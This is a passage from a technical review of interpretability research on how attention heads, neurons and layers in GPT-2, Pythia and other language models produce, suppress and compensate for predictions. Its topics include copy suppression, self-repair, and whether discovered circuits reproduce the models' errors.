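3. Three "name mover" heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The circuit also includes eight backup heads. When the researchers knocked out all three name movers, the backup heads took over and the lead fell by only 5%.

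If this account is right, repeating "Mary" as well should make the model fail more often, because both names are then duplicates. Adding text such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding an extra "John" in the same place lowered it to 0.4%. These errors don't require a faulty component, because the heads that detect repetition could be working normally on a sentence that their rule doesn't suit. However, Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand what the circuit does on these sentences.

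### Two heads that lower the right name

Two other heads in the circuit, L10H7 and L11H10, attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers. When the researchers replaced what these heads send directly to the output, the correct name's lead grew.

These heads generally lower the score of the name they attend to. The researchers passed the vectors for many names through each head's output matrix, as if the head attended only to that name. In 98% of cases, the name was among the five tokens the head lowered most, compared with 12% for an average head.

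Both heads favour "John" over "Mary", and removing their direct effect makes the model more confident in the right answer. Someone studying only this task would therefore class them as faulty. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that the heads may help the model "hedge", which would reduce the loss from confident mistakes.

The way language models are trained makes this plausible. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives its leading candidate a probability of 99% and its only rival 1%, but the leading candidate is right only 90% of the time. Its average loss is

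−0.9 ln 0.99 − 0.1 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.470.

A head that lowers the leading candidate's logit by 2.4 brings its probability down to 90%, and the average loss becomes

−0.9 ln 0.90 − 0.1 ln 0.10 ≈ 0.325.

The head pushes against the right token nine times out of ten, yet it cuts the loss by almost a third. It never changes which candidate ranks first, so measuring accuracy alone would show no benefit.

### Copy suppression in ordinary text

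*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined what L10H7 does outside the name task, using OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. It found that the head mainly lowers the scores of words that earlier components push the model to repeat.

In "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict another "love". Attention head L10H7 then attends to the "love" already in the text and lowers that word's logit, which helps "war" become the top prediction. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. It happens only when the model already predicts a word that has appeared in the text.

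The same behaviour explains L10H7's effect in the name task. The name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so L10H7 lowers "Mary". This requires no information about who received the drink. If earlier components had wrongly predicted "John", L10H7 should have lowered "John" instead, making an error less likely.

The head's weights support this explanation. When the researchers gave the head a query representing a prediction of one token, it attended most strongly to that same token for 95.72% of the vocabulary. When the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten it lowered most in 84.70% of cases. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a word, that word was among the ten it lowered most in 78.24% of cases.

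To estimate how much of the head's work this covers, the researchers removed everything else it does. They kept only its attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens. They then measured D, the difference between the altered model's predictions and the original ones, and compared it with the difference after replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average:

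share explained = 1 − D(copy suppression kept) / D(whole effect replaced).

The result was 76.9%, which is strong evidence that L10H7 has one main function across ordinary text. D measures how much the predictions change, not whether they improve, so the result doesn't mean that the head helps 76.9% of the time.

Removing the head raises the model's average loss, mostly through the head's direct effect on the logits. The increase seems to be small, since the paper's chart of these losses spans only about 3.03 to 3.044. The 5% of predictions that the head affected most accounted for half of its reduction in loss, and about 80% of the cases the researchers sampled from this group fitted their definition of copy suppression.

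The results on confidence also fit the hedging idea. Most heads make the model's predictions more concentrated, but L10H7 spreads them out and reduces overconfidence. According to one sentence in the paper's appendix, removing the head makes an overconfident model underconfident. This is probably a slip, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should increase the model's confidence.

McDougall and colleagues don't claim to know why such heads develop. Training may produce them because they limit overconfidence or correct earlier layers that copy too readily. They might also compensate for GPT-2's use of the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. Sharing a matrix can't be the only reason, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

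The negative heads oppose an answer more strongly when earlier components copy it more strongly. When the researchers removed the three name movers, the two negative heads had less to suppress and lowered "Mary" less. This weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair in later heads. A large negative contribution from L10H7 can therefore indicate that earlier components strongly support the right answer.

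### When a statement in the prompt contradicts a fact

The same two heads appear in research on facts that conflict with the prompt. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (*Competition of Mechanisms*, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They chose 10,000 facts that GPT-2 could complete correctly without the false statement. When the prompt included the false statement, GPT-2 gave the false answer a higher logit than the true one in 96% of cases.

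In GPT-2, heads L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the true answer most, mainly by lowering "Google" rather than raising "Apple". These seem to be the main heads opposing the right answer in the name task, but here they seem to do the most to suppress a false one.

It is debatable whether "Google" is an error here. The prompt begins with "Redefine", so a user might want the model to accept the new statement. Either a head that copies from the prompt or one that opposes copying can push toward the right answer, depending on what the prompt is for.

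The heads might suppress only statements that conflict with facts the model learned in training, or they might suppress any word the model is about to copy. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these explanations and reproduced most of Ortu and colleagues' results.

Like Ortu and colleagues, they multiplied the attention of chosen heads from the last position to the false word. The number of true answers GPT-2 gave to the 10,000 prompts changed as follows.

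| Factor | 0 | 1 (unmodified) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |

The model still gave mostly false answers when random heads in the same layers were strengthened by up to ten times, so the choice of heads matters. The effect also held when the wording and structure of the sentences changed. At a factor of 100, the model usually gave neither answer.

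Campregher and colleagues then replaced the false statement with the true one, so the prompt began by stating that Apple developed the iPhone. When they strengthened the heads, GPT-2's share of true answers fell below 90% at a factor of five and below 70% at ten. Pythia-6.9B's share also fell below 70% at ten, and the model often wrote "the" or "also" instead. Strengthening the heads should have made little difference if they opposed only falsehoods, so this result supports the view that they suppress copying in general, whether the statement is true or false.

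The test is better evidence of what the heads write than of when they act. Multiplying a head's attention to a position makes it respond more strongly to whatever word is there. The results show that the head lowers the score of a true word when it attends to one, and that it normally attends to true words at least slightly, because multiplying zero would have no effect. But in an unmodified run it might attend less to true statements than to false ones. Comparing its normal attention to both would show whether it is selective.

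Much of the apparent gain in factual recall also comes from another kind of copying. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the subject contains the true answer, as "Toyota Camry" contains "Toyota". At a factor of ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others, so about five in six of its true answers came from prompts that contained the answer. For Pythia-6.9B, the difference was much smaller, and its share of true answers rose from about 30% to 40% even on prompts that didn't contain the answer.

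An earlier study, *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023), had less success with the same kind of intervention. Strengthening fact-supporting heads in Pythia-1.4B on prompts about capital cities never raised the share of true answers above 20%. Campregher and colleagues suspect that Yu's team multiplied the heads' attention to every position. If so, a general copy suppressor would have suppressed useful words in the prompt as well as the false one. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so this is only one possible reason for the lower share.

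Yu's team had found that their heads dealt mainly with geography, and Campregher and colleagues confirmed that a head's role can depend on the subject. In Pythia-6.9B, L24H5 favours the false answer when the answer is a place and the true one when it is a language. Over the whole dataset, its average preference is only 0.03 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.78. A search for heads with large average effects would miss it, because its strong effects on individual prompts go in opposite directions and largely cancel out.

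### A head that raises both names

Heads can also divide a task so that one of them looks useless on its own. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the name task. Each input has two names, then one of them again, then a marker that signals the model to answer. Six names give 60 possible inputs. The models have no feed-forward layers and no normalisation, so each logit is exactly the sum of the components' contributions.

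A model with one layer and one head gave each of the two names in the input a probability of about 50%. It had learned to copy names but not to select the correct one. A model with two smaller heads and the same total number of parameters answered every input correctly.

One of the two heads writes mostly the sum of the two names' directions, which raises both names' scores. The other writes mostly their difference, which raises the right name's score and lowers the repeated one's. Adhikari calls the first role additive and the second contrastive. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate how the two heads' outputs combine.

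| | Right name | Repeated name | Each of the four other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive head | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Contrastive head | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Sum | 5 | 1 | 0 |

On its own, the additive head gives the two names the same probability, about 45%. Its precision would be 50%, and its contribution would be zero when measured by comparing the two names. On that evidence, the head is noisy and the model could do without it.

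But the contrastive head alone gives the right name a probability of only 64%, because the four names that aren't in the input are still plausible. With both heads, it reaches 96%, because the additive head's noisy promotion makes those four names less likely. This would matter far more in a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, where a two-logit lead over all the others would leave the right name with very little probability.

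Doubling the contrastive head's output would double the gap between the two names, but doubling the additive head's output would leave the gap unchanged. An experimenter looking for heads to strengthen would pick the contrastive head and might conclude that the additive one was part of the problem.

The division is less clean than in the table, because the contrastive head also writes some of the sum. When Adhikari trained the model without information about word order, both heads attended mostly to the right name, and accuracy was only about 70%. A model trained on 60 inputs is little evidence of how common such pairs are in large language models, but it does prove that a head can fail every test of selectivity and still be part of a perfect solution.

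### Copying appears before suppression

GPT-2 Small's circuit shows how a fully trained model balances copying and suppression. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed the name task through training and found a period when the balance was wrong. Pythia 160M's accuracy at choosing between the two names started near 50%, fell to 31.7% at training step 2,000, and later rose close to 100%. Nine other runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights also fell below chance, averaging 27.7% at their lowest points.

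The model was still improving on ordinary text, with its loss on a fixed sample falling steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. At its lowest point on the name task, it gave "John" an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, so accuracy here measures a preference between two unlikely words.

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads whose output made the preference worse. They used one set of prompts to select 21 of the 144 heads, then tested those heads on other prompts. They replaced each selected head's output at the last position with its average over prompts in which no name was repeated. This improved the right name's lead by 0.80 logits, slightly more than the average deficit of 0.75.

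These heads copy names from earlier in the text. When the researchers replaced the input the heads received from the first mention of "John" with that of another name, the heads supported the new name instead. In a story about John, another mention of John is often a good guess, so the heads may well have helped with ordinary text. The name task requires an exception to this pattern, which the model had not learned.

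Head L8H9 corrected the preference by lowering the logit of the repeated name. In the fully trained 160M model, it directs 93% of its attention from the last position to the second "John" and contributes −6.22 to that name's logit. Earlier in training, when accuracy was lowest, it directed less than 1% of its attention there and contributed only −0.03. A thousand steps later, as accuracy recovered, it directed 85% there and contributed −1.34.

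The researchers then copied the fully trained head's weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. They did the same in two larger Pythia models, using the head with the same role in each. The table shows the right name's average lead.

| Model | Lead at the lowest point | With the trained head | Accuracy with the trained head | Share of the eventual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
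| 160M | −0.75 | 0.85 | 68.7% | 35% |
| 410M | −0.70 | 1.88 | 89.3% | 68% |
| 1B | −0.54 | 0.98 | 81.0% | 41% |

This is better evidence than strengthening a head in a finished model, because the head's weights did develop later. It still accounts for only part of the recovery. Replacing the suppressing head's output in the finished models left accuracy at 78%, 90% and 99%, so the models must also have other ways of choosing the right name.

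The same information can change from harmful to useful as the rest of the model develops. Disrupting the 160M model's activations at the second "John" increased the right name's lead by about 0.9 logits at the lowest point but reduced it by 4.1 in the finished model. Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo-1B, though they traced copying and suppression to particular heads only in the three Pythia models.

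The suppressing heads in Pythia help with the name task. L8H9, for example, attends to the repeated name and lowers its score, as the task requires. L10H7 in GPT-2 Small works against the right name because it suppresses whichever earlier word the model already favours, which in this task is usually the right one. Predicting how a suppressing head affects accuracy therefore requires knowing which words it suppresses.

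### Late layers that spoil an answer or correct it

Researchers have reported that the answer favoured in the middle of a network can change by the output, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Later layers seem to be at fault in the first case and to have corrected a mistake in the second.

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) describes the harmful case. The researchers gave models prompts containing solved examples with either right or wrong answers. Predictions read from the early layers were similar for both kinds of prompt. After a certain layer they diverged, and accuracy with the wrong examples fell from layer to layer. Some late heads attended to the false answers and copied them, and removing these heads reduced the loss of accuracy.

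Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, describes the opposite case. The study uses pairs of prompts that differ in a small way that reverses the right answer, such as a "not". For two candidate answers A and B, Deng uses the logit lens to calculate, at each layer,

D = [logit(A) − logit(B)] on one prompt − [logit(A) − logit(B)] on the other.

Subtracting the second prompt removes any general preference for A or B. The sign of D at the last layer gives the model's final choice. If D has the opposite sign somewhere between 25% and 90% of the way through the network, Deng calls this a wrong dip. The size of the dip is the largest value that D reaches in that direction.

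The logit lens can create false dips, so Deng also transplanted activations from the middle layers into a neutral prompt to see which answer they produced. The transplants confirmed that dips exist but gave very different sizes for them in some models. In Llama-3-8B, the average dip was 0.72 with the logit lens and 0.023 with the transplants.

To test whether late layers correct the dips, Deng reduced the contribution of the last 15% of layers. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, removing that contribution entirely lowered accuracy on the negation pairs only from 98% to 95%. On another set of pairs, which depend on who did what to whom, the intervention changed the answer in 29.3% of the third with the largest dips, compared with 3.4% of the third with the smallest.

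The difference is good evidence that some right answers depend on late correction. In another of Deng's experiments, the damage came from storing the model's weights with less precision. The final margin between the answers then predicted which pairs would change, but the size of the dip hardly did. This makes it less likely that pairs with large dips are simply those where the two answers are so close that any damage would change the result.

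Yet about 70% of the pairs with the largest dips kept the same answer without any contribution from the last layers, so most of the correction must happen earlier. Deng's measure of when the model settles is consistent with this. On these pairs, D last disagreed with the final answer at 53% to 64% of the network's depth on average, depending on the model.

Late correction also isn't the only way to get these answers right. Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with a penalty on wrong preferences in the middle layers. The dip measured by transplanting shrank by 70%, and the model got 99.6% of new test items right. Fine-tuning on the answers alone reached 100% but made the dip larger.

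The two studies are compatible because the choice of prompts largely determines which pattern appears. Deng calls a preference wrong when it disagrees with the model's final answer. The models answer at least 97% of the pairs in the main set correctly, so nearly every disagreement is a mistake that later layers fix. On a prompt the model gets wrong, the same measurement would pick out a right preference that later layers overrode. Halawi and colleagues chose prompts with false examples, which make this outcome more likely.

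Depth alone therefore can't show whether a late component is harmful. That seems to depend on what information the component uses and whether that information points to the right answer for the prompt. A head that copies answers from solved examples should help when the examples are right and hurt when they are wrong. The late attention that raises "frog" after "amphibian" helps unless the sentence contains "not", and Qwen's rescue layer, which pushes towards a plus, helps only when the plus is right.

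This explanation fits both studies, but neither tests it directly. One could test it by identifying late heads on prompts with false examples, then removing the same heads on prompts with true examples and on Deng's pairs. If the heads copy whatever the prompt contains, removing them should improve accuracy when the examples are false and lower it when they are true. Deng's pairs contain no solved examples to copy, so removing the heads there would show whether late correction depends on the same heads or on different ones.

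## Whether components act independently when a model errs

Removing a head and observing how the answer changes shows what that head does only if the other components behave as they did before. Any claim that a head or neuron makes its own prediction rests on a similar assumption. A component's direct contribution doesn't show what it would have added if another component had behaved differently, which matters when a researcher is deciding which component caused an error.

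### Recalling a fact by adding up partial answers

The best case for separate contributions comes from factual recall. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, gave Pythia-2.8b 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so they could split its direct contribution according to the words it came from. They found four sources of support for the right answer:

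- **Subject heads** draw on "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- **Relation heads** draw on "country of" and promote many countries, with no preference for Italy.
- **Mixed heads** do both.
- **Feed-forward layers** at the last position also promote many countries, without favouring the right one.

The subject heads promote facts about the subject even when the prompt requires a different fact. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". The relation heads hardly respond to the subject. When the researchers patched the most important relation heads, performance did not fall on average.

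The following invented numbers show how two such groups can find an answer that neither ranks first.

| | Italy | Rome | Albania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Both groups would fail a test like Rai and colleagues', which checks whether a component ranks the right token first. If the subject heads' contribution were only a fifth as large, "Albania" would score 0.1 logits higher than "Italy", although every head would still be performing its usual function. The real model ranked "Albania" and "Rome" just behind "Italy" on this prompt.

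Even here, the components are only partly independent. Information about the subject reaches the words "country of" before the mixed heads attend to them, so these heads often favour Italy when attending to either the subject or those words. Preliminary results also suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten, and it usually ranked first, so their results provide little evidence about errors.

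### When removing one component changes the others

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested what the rest of a network does when one part is missing. They used Chinchilla 7B, a language model from DeepMind, and 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and tracked the logit of the token that the model had ranked first. They distinguished three effects:

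- The **direct effect** is the change in the logit if all later components keep their original outputs.
- The **indirect effect** is the change that comes from later components responding.
- The **total effect**, which an ablation measures, includes both. With the final normalisation held fixed, it is their sum.

For most layers and prompts, removing a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct contribution alone would have done, even though removal can also disrupt later layers. In some cases, a later attention layer promoted the token more strongly, which the researchers named the Hydra effect after the monster that grew new heads. In others, feed-forward layers that had been suppressing the token suppressed it less.

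In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Larger losses brought larger responses. This relationship was closest at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance and almost all of the response came from feed-forward layers.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads in GPT-2 came from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network. But Chinchilla 7B compensated even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause.

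Compensation and indirect effects distort the two usual measures in opposite ways. In the invented example below, each number is a component's direct contribution to the right token's lead over a wrong one. Head A writes the answer using a signal from an earlier head, P. Neuron N always cancels a third of A's contribution. Head B is a backup that acts only when A writes nothing.

| | Ordinary run | A removed | P removed |
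|---|---|---|---|
| Head P | 0.0 | Removed | Removed |
| Head A | 3.0 | Removed | −1.5 |
| Neuron N | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Head B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Lead of the right token | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The middle column leaves out both A and P. Leaving out P makes no further difference because P acts only through A. A contributes 3.0 logits, but removing it lowers the total by only 1.0, because N no longer has anything to counteract and B makes up part of the loss. The ablation therefore makes A look a third as important as its direct contribution suggests.

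P has a direct contribution of zero, yet removing it alone lowers the lead by 3.0 and makes the model choose the wrong token. With P removed, A is the only component that favours the wrong token, although it responds to its input as it always does. A researcher looking for faulty components in that run would list A and overlook P. In the ordinary run, the researcher would list only N, even though N supports the right token when A favours the wrong one.

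Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation in ordinary text, removing single heads instead of whole layers. They measured it as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 logits and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3 through what is called self-repair. Researchers examined the 2% of tokens to which each head contributed most. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing a head that supported the right token raised that token's logit. If removing a head makes an error disappear, that is therefore weak evidence that the head was pushing the model toward the error.

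Some of this compensation comes from the final normalisation, which rescales the remaining contributions. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution, but they treat the figure as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values.

A few feed-forward neurons often provided much of the remaining compensation for a removed head by opposing the right token less. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of head L30H8's contribution in more than 40% of cases. The neurons involved differ between prompts. When the researchers removed a head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

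### Backups and counterweights

Later studies disagree about whether the compensating components switch on when other components are missing or were active all along. The name task in GPT-2 Small seems to support the first view. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers, and the right name's lead fell by only 0.28 from 2.57. Removing the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. If the heads acted independently, that ratio would be close to one.

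To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measured how much the effect of removing each head grew after they removed the name movers. This score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard score taken from the intact model. A search based on ordinary runs can therefore easily miss backup heads.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that the backup heads respond to the same signal as the name movers, but the name movers normally act first and cancel it. When given the residual stream that the name movers receive, the backups began copying names too. The researchers call the idea speculative, and they noticed no self-repair for some basic heads, such as those that record the previous token.

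In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for the second view. They studied four models that had to judge whether a statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the strength of the verdict. The researchers changed these key neurons by degrees and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and other directions. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

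contribution = constant + γλ.

Here λ is 1 in an ordinary run, 0 when the key neurons carry no information about the verdict, and −1 when they are given their values from the opposite statement. In 52 cases γ was negative, so the component opposed the right verdict more as the signal for that verdict grew stronger. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. One in Gemma contributed −2.1 logits in ordinary runs but up to +3.9 when the researchers reversed the signal strongly enough.

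Such a neuron would look faulty in a list of direct contributions, but it would reduce the resulting error if the key neurons were wrong. The experiment shows this only for errors the researchers created, because they chose statements the models judged correctly.

Ahmad and colleagues think that counterweights explain self-repair in general. In the name task, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the straight line, all as counterweights. But *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that at least two kinds of response exist. In Pythia-410M, removing ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text increased the contribution of backup heads and almost eliminated copy suppression. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads still weakened copy suppression, but hardly affected the backup heads. The backup heads must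 therefore depend on something else that changes when the retrieval heads are removed.

Layers respond to one another in ordinary runs too. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction.

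These corrections were especially frequent at numbers, brackets and punctuation, which make up much of the prompts in the parentheses and arithmetic studies. They are strongest in the first two thirds of the network, so they should distort the direct contributions of early and middle layers more than those of late heads. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the name task may give too simple a picture of newer models.

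### Circuits that leave out the model's errors

A circuit should be a better explanation than a list, because it includes the connections between components. Researchers usually test one by replacing everything outside it with neutral values and checking that it still performs the task. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether circuits that pass this test also make the model's mistakes. They used two measures:

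- **Correct agreement** is the share of the prompts the model gets right on which the circuit gives the same answer.
- **Error agreement** is the share of the prompts the model gets wrong on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

On the name task, GPT-2 Small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The researchers tested Wang and colleagues' circuit and three that automated methods had found. They replaced each output excluded from the circuit either with its average over prompts containing three different names ("mean ablation") or with its value on a single such prompt ("resampling").

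| Circuit | Size | Correct agreement, mean ablation | Error agreement, mean ablation | Correct agreement, resampling | Error agreement, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | About 260 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

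Under mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit picks the right name on about 85% of the prompts that the full model gets wrong. Since there are only two names to choose from, the circuit reproduces the model's error on only about 15% of these prompts. It is therefore a much better explanation of how GPT-2 can do the task than of why it sometimes fails.

The automated methods look for circuits that match the full model's output probabilities, including when it errs, but the model erred on only 135 of the 13,000 search prompts. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors and fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. The rarity of errors can't fully explain why circuits match them less often. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, 38.4% of the search examples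 for Gemma-2 were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones.

Errors are also often close decisions, in which a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the answer. The researchers therefore compared errors with right answers that had equally narrow margins. For Llama-3.1 on ARC-Challenge, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 54.9% of the errors but only 46.7% of these right answers, down from 80.0% without the margin control. In that case, the circuit had seemed worse at reproducing errors mostly because they were close decisions. On the name task, controlling for margin narrowed the gap but never closed it. Wang and colleagues' circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the right answers and 14.8% of the errors under mean ablation.

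The gap was also smaller on a task in which a four-layer model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. One EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers. With 14 possible names, the circuit is very unlikely to have matched that many errors by chance. But a small gap can also be a bad sign. For a circuit that researchers had found by hand, switching from mean ablation to resampling reduced the gap from 41.3 to 8.2 points, mainly because agreement on right answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

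### How omitted heads change the chosen name

To find out what Wang and colleagues' circuit lacked, Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add. They treated each head at each position in the sentence as a separate node, which gave 3,574 candidates, and chose 63. They then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors but lost 106 right answers.

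Adding comparable sets of random nodes raised error agreement to between 17% and 41%, with a median of 29%. So restoring almost any heads raises agreement a little, but restoring the chosen ones raises it much more.

The added heads must supply information that differs between prompts, not just a general preference for the repeated name. When the researchers instead added a constant to that name's score in the original circuit, with the same loss of correct agreement, error agreement reached only 20.4%.

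A similar control gave the opposite result for Qwen-2.5 on ARC-Challenge. Adding one constant for each answer letter raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. Much of what that circuit lost could therefore be a fixed preference for certain letters, like that of a label-biased component.

Zhang and colleagues traced two routes through which the added heads produce the 137 errors in the name task. Both change where the name movers attend. An attention weight depends on how well a query vector from the current position matches a key vector from an earlier position, and each route changes one of these vectors.

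The first route changes the queries. Some added heads carry information about the object, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to". This alters how the S-inhibition heads use the repeated name, and the name movers then attend more to the wrong person. Putting only this altered inhibition signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. Replacing the object information with that from a sentence about a "snack" corrected 107 errors in the larger circuit. Holding the inhibition heads' outputs fixed removed 68 of those corrections. The other 39 remained, so the object also has some influence by other paths.

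In the second route, five first-layer heads change the keys by altering the representation of the right name where it appears in the sentence. The name movers then attend to it less and raise its score less, while the negative name movers attend to it more and lower its score more. Copying only the altered keys at that position into the original circuit reproduced 35 errors, and copying the keys at either mention of the wrong name reproduced none. Since 120 and 35 add up to 18 more than 137, at least 18 of the errors can be reproduced by either route alone.

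These experiments show that the added heads can produce the same mistakes as the model when the heads outside the circuit are fixed at their averages. In the intact model, those heads may also contribute to the mistakes. The study traced errors in only one circuit, and the researchers chose the added heads partly because they could reproduce errors.

### What a list of faulty components leaves out

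In the second route, the five first-layer heads act at the position of the right name, so their direct contribution to the answer is exactly zero. A list of direct contributions would include the name movers and negative name movers that write the result, but not the first-layer heads that changed what those movers attend to. Two of the five, L0H1 and L0H10, are also in Wang and colleagues' circuit, where they act at a different position and help detect the repeated name. The same head can therefore help find the right name when it acts at one position and contribute to an error when it acts at another.

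This limits what we can conclude from Rai and colleagues' labels. A head that promotes "))" when the line needs ")))" may be responding normally to a wrong count from an earlier layer, in which case the fault is in the count. RASteer's success doesn't rule this out, because strengthening a head also changes what later components receive. Removing one head at a time, as Agarwal and colleagues did when they tested late heads on sign errors, may also understate a head's role if other components compensate.

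Checking whether a proposed list of sound and faulty components reproduces the full model's errors would be a useful test of the list. On parentheses, researchers could keep the listed components, together with the earlier ones that supply their inputs, and replace the outputs of all others with averages. If this circuit correctly writes ")))" where the full model wrongly writes "))", the list lacks something that causes the error.

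If a late head on the list favours the wrong token, the next step is to give it the queries, keys and other inputs it received on a similar prompt that the model got right. If the head then favours the right token, its error came from a mistake earlier in the model.
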